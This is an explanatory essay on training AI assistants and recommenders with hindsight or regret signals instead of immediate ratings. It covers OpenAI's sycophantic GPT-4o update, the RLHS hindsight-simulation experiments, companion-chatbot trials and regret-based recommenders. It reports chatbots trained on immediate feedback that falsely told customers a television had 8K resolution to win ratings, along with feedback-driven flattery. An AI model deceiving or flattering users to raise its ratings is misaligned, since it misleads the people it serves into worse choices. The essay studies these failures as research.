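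Training an assistant to reduce regret could make things worse. Suppose a woman sends her ex-boyfriend an accusing message that an assistant wrote, and he replies angrily. She will probably regret sending it if the assistant admits that the message was a mistake, but she may not if the assistant tells her that his anger proves the accusation. A developer who rewarded the assistant for low regret would be rewarding the second response.

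The high ratings in this group may also partly reflect how the language models identified its members. Comments such as "you've opened my eyes" counted as one sign of a false belief, and people who write them are likely to be pleased with the conversation. Less grateful users may have adopted equally false beliefs without leaving a sign that the models could detect.

Regret also counted only if the user voiced it in the same conversation. A woman who left her husband on an assistant's advice and regretted it six months later would have had to reopen that conversation and say so to be counted. The researchers therefore think their figures probably understate how often harm occurred.

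The data also cannot show how the same users would have rated a different answer. Users choose whether to rate a conversation, and Anthropic notes that they are more likely to rate one that stands out as very good or very bad. The grading was also imperfect. Over 95% of the language model's grades fell within one level of a human's, but that measure counts grading a "mild" conversation as "moderate", or the reverse, as agreement.

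### How ratings helped to produce a flattering ChatGPT

When a company uses ratings to train an assistant, they influence how it behaves. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of what went wrong.

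Several reward signals scored the model's answers during training, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI also relied on users' approval when it decided to release the update. A small number of users had tried it and seemed to like it, so the company went ahead even though some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April and later called the decision to release it "the wrong call".

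The user test was therefore a poor check on the training, because both relied on how much people liked the answers they had just received. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI published no figures that separate out the effect of the ratings. User feedback was among the signals the company was monitoring when it recognised the problem, two days after the release.

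In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This change would help with advice that disappoints people within weeks, but not with advice that leaves them mistaken and satisfied.

Many companies first use ratings to train a preference model, which predicts the answer people would prefer, and then use that model to train the assistant. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited an assistant to take over the user's judgement, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and looked at which answers the preference model scored highest. Choosing the highest-scoring answers barely changed the share of disempowering ones. The model didn't favour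 such answers as strongly as users' ratings would suggest, but it didn't reliably penalise them either.

### Why an immediate rating can reward a lie

People who rate advice before acting on it are partly rating what they expect to happen. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this creates a problem for training, because the assistant's own words shape those expectations. An assistant can earn a better rating by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic.

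In one example, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution, which gives a very sharp picture. A shop's chatbot can see each television's features, but the customer has to ask about them.

| Television | Price | 8K resolution |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | Yes |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified |
| C | $1,438 | Yes |

A chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that B had 8K resolution, and the customer chose it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

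Liang and colleagues score each purchase by what they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something without the required feature scores −1. Otherwise the score is

lowest price of any suitable item ÷ price paid

so if B turns out not to have 8K resolution, buying it scores −1, C scores 1, and A scores 1,438 ÷ 1,860 ≈ 0.77.

Suppose the customer gives five stars to the chatbot that promised 8K for $1,010 and four stars to the one that recommended C. Training on those ratings would make the false claim more likely. If the customer rated the chatbots after the television arrived, the first might get one star and the second might still get four, so training would favour the honest answer.

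The later rating is still open to outcome bias. If the chatbot made up the claim that B had 8K resolution and the claim turned out to be true, the customer would be delighted with the chatbot. Under the same scoring rule, recommending B would have a higher expected score than recommending C only if B had more than about an 87% chance of being suitable.

### Simulating what happens next

Letting people suffer the consequences of bad advice to collect better ratings would be slow and sometimes unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the consequences, a method they call hindsight simulation. A real or simulated customer talks to the assistant and makes a decision. A "world model", which can be another language model, then predicts the outcome, such as whether the television has the required feature. An evaluator who has seen both the conversation and the outcome then rates the service.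 Training uses this hindsight feedback instead of an immediate rating.

The theoretical argument compares two estimates of how well things will go for the user:

foresight value = expected utility, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected utility, given what the world model predicts

The assistant can raise the immediate rating by making an empty promise, but this won't raise the hindsight rating as long as the world model predicts the facts without seeing the conversation. The world model may still make mistakes about televisions, but the assistant's claims can't cause them.

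Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how much of the future an evaluator needs to see. They assume that each step into the future counts for less than the one before, by a factor γ between 0 and 1. If the evaluator sees N steps, the part of the comparison they miss can be at most

γ^(N+1)

of the largest possible difference between two futures. As N grows, this shrinks towards zero, and the evaluator's choices approach those they would make if they could see everything.

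How quickly it shrinks depends on γ. If each day counts for 90% as much as the day before, 30 days of hindsight leave out at most 0.9³¹, or about 4%. If each day counts for 99% as much, the maximum is 0.99³¹, or about 73%. A month of hindsight therefore guarantees very little for someone who cares about next year nearly as much as next week.

The proof also assumes that evaluators correctly weigh what they have seen, apart from some random error. The experiments on memory and hindsight give reasons to doubt this, since people neglect how long an experience lasted and blame sensible decisions for unlucky results.

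### Shops, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that recommended products, restaurants or online courses. In each setting, the user could choose one of three options or none, and the chatbot had the price and eight features of each option. The chatbots were two fairly small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the user, predicted the outcome and gave the feedback, so the training used no human ratings.

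They used two common training methods, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). In PPO, a reward model learns to imitate the evaluator's choices and then scores new answers as the assistant produces them. DPO adjusts the assistant to fit a fixed set of comparisons, without a reward model. The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

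| Training method and feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, the simulated customers were almost perfectly satisfied, although on average they would have been better off buying nothing. The gap between satisfaction and utility was larger with PPO than with DPO. With hindsight feedback, utility rose above zero to 0.18, still well below the 1 that a customer would score by always buying the cheapest suitable item.

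For restaurants and courses too, training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while training on hindsight raised utility. Hindsight training on shopping also seemed to make the assistant more truthful in general. On a set of tests for made-up information, where higher scores are better, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before either kind of training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight.

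Liang and colleagues also replaced the large world model with the small assistant's own model, which predicted outcomes less accurately. With PPO, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. This supports their claim that a rough simulation can still be useful, at least for predicting something as simple as whether a product has a feature.

### Asking real people before and after

The researchers then recruited 200 Americans online and randomly gave each a chatbot trained on one of the two kinds of feedback. Participants received a shopping requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers used returns to measure regret.

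| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

One chatbot served people far better than the other. The first ratings hardly distinguished the two, but the second ratings did. Liang and colleagues' paper, published in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026, provides good evidence that asking for ratings later can correct a serious mistake.

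However, the study made it easy for buyers to correct their first rating. Nobody spent their own money or had to live with the television, and the task took about five minutes. Before the second rating, the researchers told buyers whether the item met the requirement. True utility mainly measures the same thing, so the second rating was very likely to agree with it. In ordinary life, people have to discover for themselves that an assistant misled them.

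The study also doesn't establish that a language model is a good substitute for human evaluators in general. In a separate check, groups of 30 people compared two chatbots in each of ten shopping scenarios, and the language model agreed with the majority every time. But a model that agreed with the majority only three-quarters of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about once in 18 attempts.

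### Where simulated hindsight falls short

Even in the shop, a customer can be worse off without learning why. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight claimed that only the $950 machine was suitable, and the customer chose it.

This training used "partial hindsight", in which the evaluator learns about the item the customer bought but not about the others. The expensive dishwasher works and has the right racks, so the customer has nothing to complain about and never learns that $180 went to waste. "Oracle hindsight", in which the evaluator learns about every option, could expose the mistake. It is easy to provide when a researcher has written the list of options, but nobody has a list of the other ways someone might have spent an evening or handled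 a quarrel.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not handle consequences that unfold in stages over a long period. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to confront her sister about a loan. The world model would have to predict what the sister says, whether they are still speaking at Christmas, and how much the woman minds if they aren't. Someone would also have to decide whether getting the money back matters more than the friendship. The researchers avoided such questions for a television by defining success as having one feature at a low price.

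Simulation errors could also systematically favour one kind of advice. The world model doesn't see the conversation, so the assistant can't use it to make the predictions more optimistic, but both models may have learned the same mistaken ideas about people. If the world model always predicts that people feel better after standing up for themselves, training will reward the assistant for recommending confrontation.

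The users who adopted conspiracy theories are a harder case. A customer who has bought the wrong television finds out when he switches it on, but a man who wrongly believes his family is plotting against him may never get such clear evidence. If a simulated version of him still believes it, it will give the assistant another good rating. Hindsight simulation could help if the evaluator were someone else who could see that there was no plot, but the improvement would then come from knowing the truth rather than from the passage of time.

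### Advice that people follow

The trial by Luettgau and colleagues, introduced in the first section, suggests that companies would get a poor measure of benefit if they tracked whether users follow an assistant's advice instead of collecting ratings.

Participants talked to GPT-4o about health, careers or relationships, and two to three weeks later they reported what they had done and how they felt. A control group talked to a chatbot about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants completed the study. In the advice groups, 75.6% reported following the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group. Many people apparently act on a suggestion from a friendly conversation even when they haven't asked for help with a problem.

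Even among people whose problems were very severe, 62% reported following the advice. But receiving personal advice temporarily lowered well-being, and by the follow-up the advice groups were doing no better or worse than people who had talked about hobbies.

The trial compared two kinds of conversation, so it can't show whether either was better than no conversation. Some versions of the chatbot had access to personal details, such as participants' earlier survey answers. People who used these versions followed the advice slightly more often (77.7% compared with 73.6%) and reported higher well-being than people who received advice without personalisation. So higher rates of following advice were sometimes accompanied by higher well-being, even though the advice had no overall advantage over talking about hobbies.

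*Tailored to you* cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) in which few people adopted an assistant's moral advice when it came with poor justifications. This skepticism offers some protection against advice that sounds bad, but less against the confident false claims in the shopping experiments.

### Companions that people enjoy less but want more

A rating given after a month can correct an early one without showing whether the product benefits the user. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to chatbots that varied in how much they sought a personal relationship with the user. The more relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user. People at first found these versions much more engaging than the others, but the gap shrank over the month.

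Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences of the kind companies use in training overstate how much people will approve of this behaviour in the long run. Waiting for the later ratings would give a developer a more accurate idea of how engaging the behaviour is. But the relationship-seeking versions were still four points ahead at the end, so the developer would probably choose one of them anyway.

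The trial found no discernible benefit to users' psychological and social health from four weeks of conversations. Compared with participants who discussed British politics, those who talked about personal and emotional matters relied on the chatbot more, for example by acting on its advice or wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. The gap in reliance grew from about 7 points out of 100 in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Yet over the month, the emotional group rated the chatbot about 4 points less helpful than the politics group did, so greater reliance was not a sign that people found it more useful.

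People's attachment also grew as their enjoyment faded. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and those with relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder on average. Sadness rose in every group over the month, and fastest with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Meanwhile, participants felt less and less that the chatbot understood them. If a company had asked users in that last week whether they would miss their companion, it would have received its most favourable answers from people whose enjoyment had been falling for a month.

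## Regret as a design objective in recommenders

Recommenders are systems that choose which videos, posts or places to show each person. People often regret time they spend on recommended videos, so a company that distrusts its users' immediate ratings might design its recommender to minimise their later regret instead. But "regret" can mean at least three things, and a recommender that minimises the regret users report may serve them less well than it could.

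### Three meanings of regret

Regret is a feeling in psychology, but in statistics and computer science it is an amount that someone has lost, whether or not anyone feels bad about it.

Suppose a video app can show a woman either a comedy channel she already watches or a new one. The familiar channel is worth 5 to her. The new one is worth 10 if it suits her and 2 if it doesn't. Both outcomes are equally likely, so it is worth 6 on average.

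The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule for choices like this in 1951. For each way things could turn out, he measured regret as the value of the best option minus the value of the chosen one, much as Coricelli and colleagues later did for gambles.

| | Regret if the new channel suits her | Regret if it doesn't | Average regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the familiar channel | 10 − 5 = 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
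| Show the new channel | 0 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 1.5 | 3 |

Savage's minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is the new channel. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so it is useful when nobody knows how likely each outcome is.

Computer scientists also use regret to judge bandit algorithms, which are named after the slot machines called one-armed bandits. These algorithms choose repeatedly between options and have to learn how much reward each one gives. Their cumulative regret is the total difference in reward between the best option and the chosen one over all the rounds.

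Suppose the woman uses the app on 20 evenings. Always showing her the familiar channel loses 5 every evening if the new one would have suited her and nothing if it wouldn't, for an average total of 50. Trying the new channel once and then keeping whichever is better loses an average total of 1.5. Experimenting therefore helps an algorithm minimise cumulative regret.

### The channel nobody saw

Minimising the average regret in the table would not harm users. Someone who always knew the right choice would get 10 half the time and 5 the other half, or 7.5 on average. An option's average regret is 7.5 minus its average value (7.5 − 5 = 2.5 and 7.5 − 6 = 1.5), so the option with the least average regret always has the highest average value.

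The company makes a worse choice if it uses stated regret instead. Suppose it shows the new channel to 1,000 users and the familiar one to another 1,000, then asks them all whether they regret what they watched. In the first group, about 500 people say yes, because they got a channel worth 2 when they could have had one worth 5. In the second group, nobody does, because they enjoyed their usual channel and don't know about the other one. The company therefore shows everyone the familiar channel, and its users lose an average of 1 point each, a loss that no survey about regret will reveal.

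People sometimes regret rejecting an option whose result they never saw, but a user can't regret rejecting a channel the app never offered her.

### Why regret favours the default

Even users who know about both channels may blame themselves more for trying the wrong one than for missing the right one. In *The Psychology of Preferences* (1982), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two investors. One thinks about switching his shares to another company but keeps them, while the other switches. Each ends up $1,200 worse off than if he had done the opposite. When asked who feels more regret, 92% of people chose the man who switched.

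Suppose each point lost by trying a new channel hurts twice as much as a point lost by staying with the familiar one. The new channel then causes an average felt regret of 2 × 1.5 = 3, compared with 2.5 for the familiar one. Even if every user were shown what they had missed, the better channel would no longer have the lower felt regret.

Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron studied a related reluctance to act in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990). They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children, and a vaccine that prevented it but could also kill. Many would accept the vaccine only if its risk of death was well below 10 in 10,000, although vaccinating would save lives at any risk below that figure. Psychologists call this omission bias, a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over equal or smaller harm caused by acting.

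Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb disputed this evidence in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions* (2003). When they made the risks of vaccinating and not vaccinating equal, a clear majority of participants chose to vaccinate, and they argued that earlier measures of people's preferences had exaggerated the reluctance to do so. People's choices depended more on which bad outcome they expected to regret, which led some to vaccinate and others not to. If Connolly and Reb are right, regret doesn't always favour inaction, and a company would have to find out which mistake its users expect to regret.

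Thinking about regret can also push people towards safe choices that require action. In *The Influence of Anticipating Regret and Responsibility on Purchase Decisions*, Itamar Simonson (1992) asked some shoppers to imagine how they would feel if they chose wrongly. They became more likely to pick a well-known brand over a cheaper, less familiar one, and to buy something on sale now instead of waiting for a better sale. Showing users the question "Will you regret this?" before each video might similarly steer them towards famous channels.

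This caution may reinforce itself. In *A Regret-Induced Status Quo Bias*, Nicolle, Fleming and colleagues (2011) gave people difficult visual judgements with a default answer. People regretted their mistakes more after rejecting the default than after accepting it. Brain activity that was stronger after mistaken rejections also predicted that people would accept the default next time.

The effect can reverse after earlier bad outcomes. *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (2002), by Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues, described football coaches whose teams had just lost. One coach changed his players for the next match and another didn't, and both lost again. People thought the coach who had changed nothing would feel more regret. Users who are tired of their feed may likewise regret sticking with it, so regret data could favour novelty for unhappy users and caution for contented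 ones. People also name more missed chances when they look back over many years than over the past week, so asking soon after a session worsens the tilt towards caution.

Defaults affect what people choose on real platforms too. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites an internal Meta document about a setting that hides how many likes a post has. When users had to turn the setting on, 0.72% did, while 35% left it on when it was the default. Regret is only one possible reason for the difference, since many people probably never noticed the setting or couldn't be bothered to change it.

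### From a few answers to a ranking

Most large platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, meaning the chance that a user will click, watch, like or comment. Many also survey users about particular posts, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" Cunningham and colleagues report that five of the seven platforms at a workshop were already using such surveys.

A platform can't ask users about every post, so it surveys a small random sample of them. Engineers then train a model to predict the answers from data on the post, the user and the user's past behaviour. The model can estimate any user's answer about any post, and the ranking formula adds this estimate to the engagement predictions.

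Suppose a user has an 80% chance of finishing video A and a 30% chance of calling it worth her time, while for video B the chances are 50% and 70%. Ranking by the chance of finishing puts A first. If the platform adds the survey prediction with a weight of w, the scores are

A = 0.8 + 0.3w

B = 0.5 + 0.7w

and B comes first once w is above 0.75. Someone at the company has to choose that weight, and the survey answers alone don't determine it.

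The predictions are rough. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation. They can still improve a feed on average, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular person will value a particular video.

The choice of survey question also matters. "Worth your time" is a low bar, and workshop participants said people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale. YouTube has used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", which leaves more room to distinguish a decent video from a memorable one.

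Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a recent system of this kind for short videos. The trade news site PPC Land reports in *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) that randomly chosen users answer "How well does this video match your interests?" on a five-point scale. These answers are extremely sparse, so Meta's model draws on the platform's existing predictions of what users will do. Meta says the change increased engagement, retention and satisfaction.

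Those are Meta's own claims, and a video can match someone's interests without benefiting them. A man trying to give up gambling might truthfully rate a casino video five out of five for matching his interests. Retention, which measures whether users keep coming back, has the same weakness. When researchers have measured well-being directly, even large ranking changes have typically moved it by less than 0.05 standard deviations.

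### Watching more than one wants

A company could rank by engagement in good faith, believing that people watch what they like. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a company to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest hoped he would take it away.

In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a planning side. After each video, the impulsive side starts another with probability p, and otherwise the planning side decides whether to stop. The planning side stays interested after each video with probability q. A video is worth v while that interest lasts and nothing afterwards, and it always takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. On average,

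videos watched = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

In both formulas, the part with q covers the videos the user wants, and the part with p covers those she watches after she would rather have stopped. Suppose that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8:

| Chance that impulse starts the next video (p) | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Total | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
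| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

A company that sees only the total would think each change was an improvement. If p rises any further, the user is better off never opening the app, so she quits and her viewing drops from ten videos to none.

It might seem that the company should minimise the unwanted videos, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "regretful use". They warn against it, because someone who never opens the app has no regretful use at all. Videos that are hard to stop watching can also be better videos. If the ones that raise p to 0.5 are worth 2.4 each instead of 2, the benefit is

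(2.4 − 1) ÷ 0.2 − 1 = 6

which is more than the 5 she would get from duller videos she could always stop watching. A company that cut regretful use to zero would make her worse off.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out when engagement is a good guide. If changes that lengthen sessions also tend to lower satisfaction, a video platform should rely less on engagement. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the videos are probably valuable but hard to stop watching, and the platform could help people stop. This approach needs far fewer survey answers than predicting how each user will feel about each video.

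The model assumes that the planning side knows what the user really wants, although people's plans can be too strict.

### Comparing feeds with what users say they want

Researchers outside the platforms have tested whether feeds ranked by engagement match users' own wishes. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person, and also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

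Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets among the newest ones. The algorithm's tweets were also angrier and more hostile to the other political side. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets users wanted.

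Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same. A user might like such a feed and never regret it, without learning what her opponents think.

The simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, half of them picked by the algorithm. With more to choose from, it might have found polite tweets from the other side that people were happy to read. The participants also rated the tweets immediately, so the study doesn't show which ones they would have valued later.

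*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared people's feeds with their general values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition. The study collected posts from 715 Americans who used X, formerly Twitter, in autumn 2024. The values in posts from accounts people followed tended to match their own (an average correlation of 0.30). The values that the algorithm promoted tended to conflict with their own (−0.15), especially for Democrats (−0.23). When the study was repeated, the correlation with algorithm-promoted values was slightly positive for Republicans and still negative for Democrats.

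Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain this. People tend to like and repost what fits their values, but they also reply to posts that annoy them. The algorithm has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so someone who argues with a post may get more posts like it. The researchers haven't tested this explanation directly, and their data on individual behaviour include only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

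### A recommender that can hold back

Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, try to build regret into a recommender without asking users how they feel. They consider apps that suggest places to go, where a bad suggestion wastes a journey as well as an evening. Their recommender estimates how much each person would enjoy a place and subtracts the cost of getting there. It then compares the result with the best alternative and suggests the place only if the expected regret is below a set limit, so it suggests nothing if no place qualifies.

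This regret is a calculated loss, like Savage's. It differs from the regret of a bandit algorithm, which Uğurel and Yabe describe as the platform's loss from recommending badly rather than the user's loss from following the recommendation.

They tested the idea on 250 simulated travellers over 60 simulated days:

| | Average benefit per trip | Worse off than with their own choice |
|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.052 | – |
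| Ordinary recommender | 0.089 | 39.7% |
| Recommender with a regret limit | 0.242 | 31.3% |
| Recommender that knows everyone's preferences | 0.377 | 27.8% |

The limit closed about 53% of the gap between the ordinary recommender and the one with perfect knowledge of preferences (the paper's text gives roughly two thirds, but its figures don't support that). With the limit, the share of people made worse off also fell by about a fifth.

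The best limit ruled out only the suggestions with the most expected regret. Stricter limits lowered the average benefit because the recommender withheld suggestions too often and left people with their own, usually worse, choices. For example, a limit of 1 would rule out both comedy channels, whose expected regrets are 2.5 and 1.5, even though the new channel is a good recommendation.

The researchers specified the simulated travellers' preferences, so they could calculate exactly what each traveller had missed. A real company would have to estimate this for people who may never have tried the alternative. Estimating it from stated regret would bring back the bias towards familiar things.

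### Finding out what users missed

The most direct remedy is random exploration, in which the recommender sometimes shows people things it wouldn't normally choose. If the video app shows the new channel to 50 of its 1,000 users, about 25 will love it and 25 will wish they had watched something else. The company can then show more of it to the people it suits.

Exploration doesn't help if the company measures only regret, because it would again find that half the people who tried the new channel regretted it. The company also has to track the results for long enough. Cunningham and colleagues describe a change at YouTube that demoted "trashy" videos. After three weeks, people were watching 0.5% less than before, but after three months they were watching more than people whose feeds hadn't changed.

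A company should also experiment only where the worst outcome is mild, which is a sensible use of Savage's rule. Half an hour of unfunny comedy does little harm and helps show what someone likes, but a random diet video could seriously harm a user with an eating disorder.

Measuring endorsement as well as regret solves part of the problem, provided that the company asks how much people gained. Suppose half the viewers of a new channel regret watching it and half are very glad they did, while viewers of a familiar channel are contented but neither very glad nor regretful. If the company subtracts the share of users who regret a channel from the share who are very glad they watched it, both channels score 0. If users instead rate what they watched from 0 to 10, and their ratings match its value to them, the new channel averages 6 and the familiar one 5.

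A company can also ask users about missed opportunities. In a 2023 survey, YouTube asked users which problems they had noticed on their homepage that day, and one option was "Too few videos from new topics/channels". People can notice that a feed has become repetitive without knowing what else it could have shown them. The company can't learn from this answer which new channels they would like, so the answer is more useful for deciding which users should get more recommendations from unfamiliar topics and channels.

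### Lowering expectations to lower regret

A recommender rewarded for low regret could reduce regret by lowering users' expectations, without recommending anything better. People often judge an experience against what they expected. If a user expects a video worth 6 and gets one worth 2, it falls 4 points short of her expectations. If the app had warned her that the video was probably mediocre, she might not have been disappointed, but the video would still be worth 2. An AI assistant could do the same by adding "this may not work" to all its advice, including advice it could easily have improved.

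Honest warnings are useful, so a company shouldn't penalise every warning. It can check whether warnings are accurate by comparing the app's predictions with users' later ratings. If people regularly enjoy videos much more than predicted, the warnings are too negative, and some users will have skipped videos they would have loved. The company could also offer a random group the same videos without the warnings. If the warnings reduce regret but don't improve people's choices, they have changed only what people expect.

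Regret can also fall because the unhappiest users leave, so the company should follow everyone who was using the app when a change began, including those who later deleted the app.

Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can also game these surveys by trying different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a change it already wanted to make. A company that wants others to trust its regret figures should choose the question before it sees the results, and let outside researchers ask some of its users a different question.
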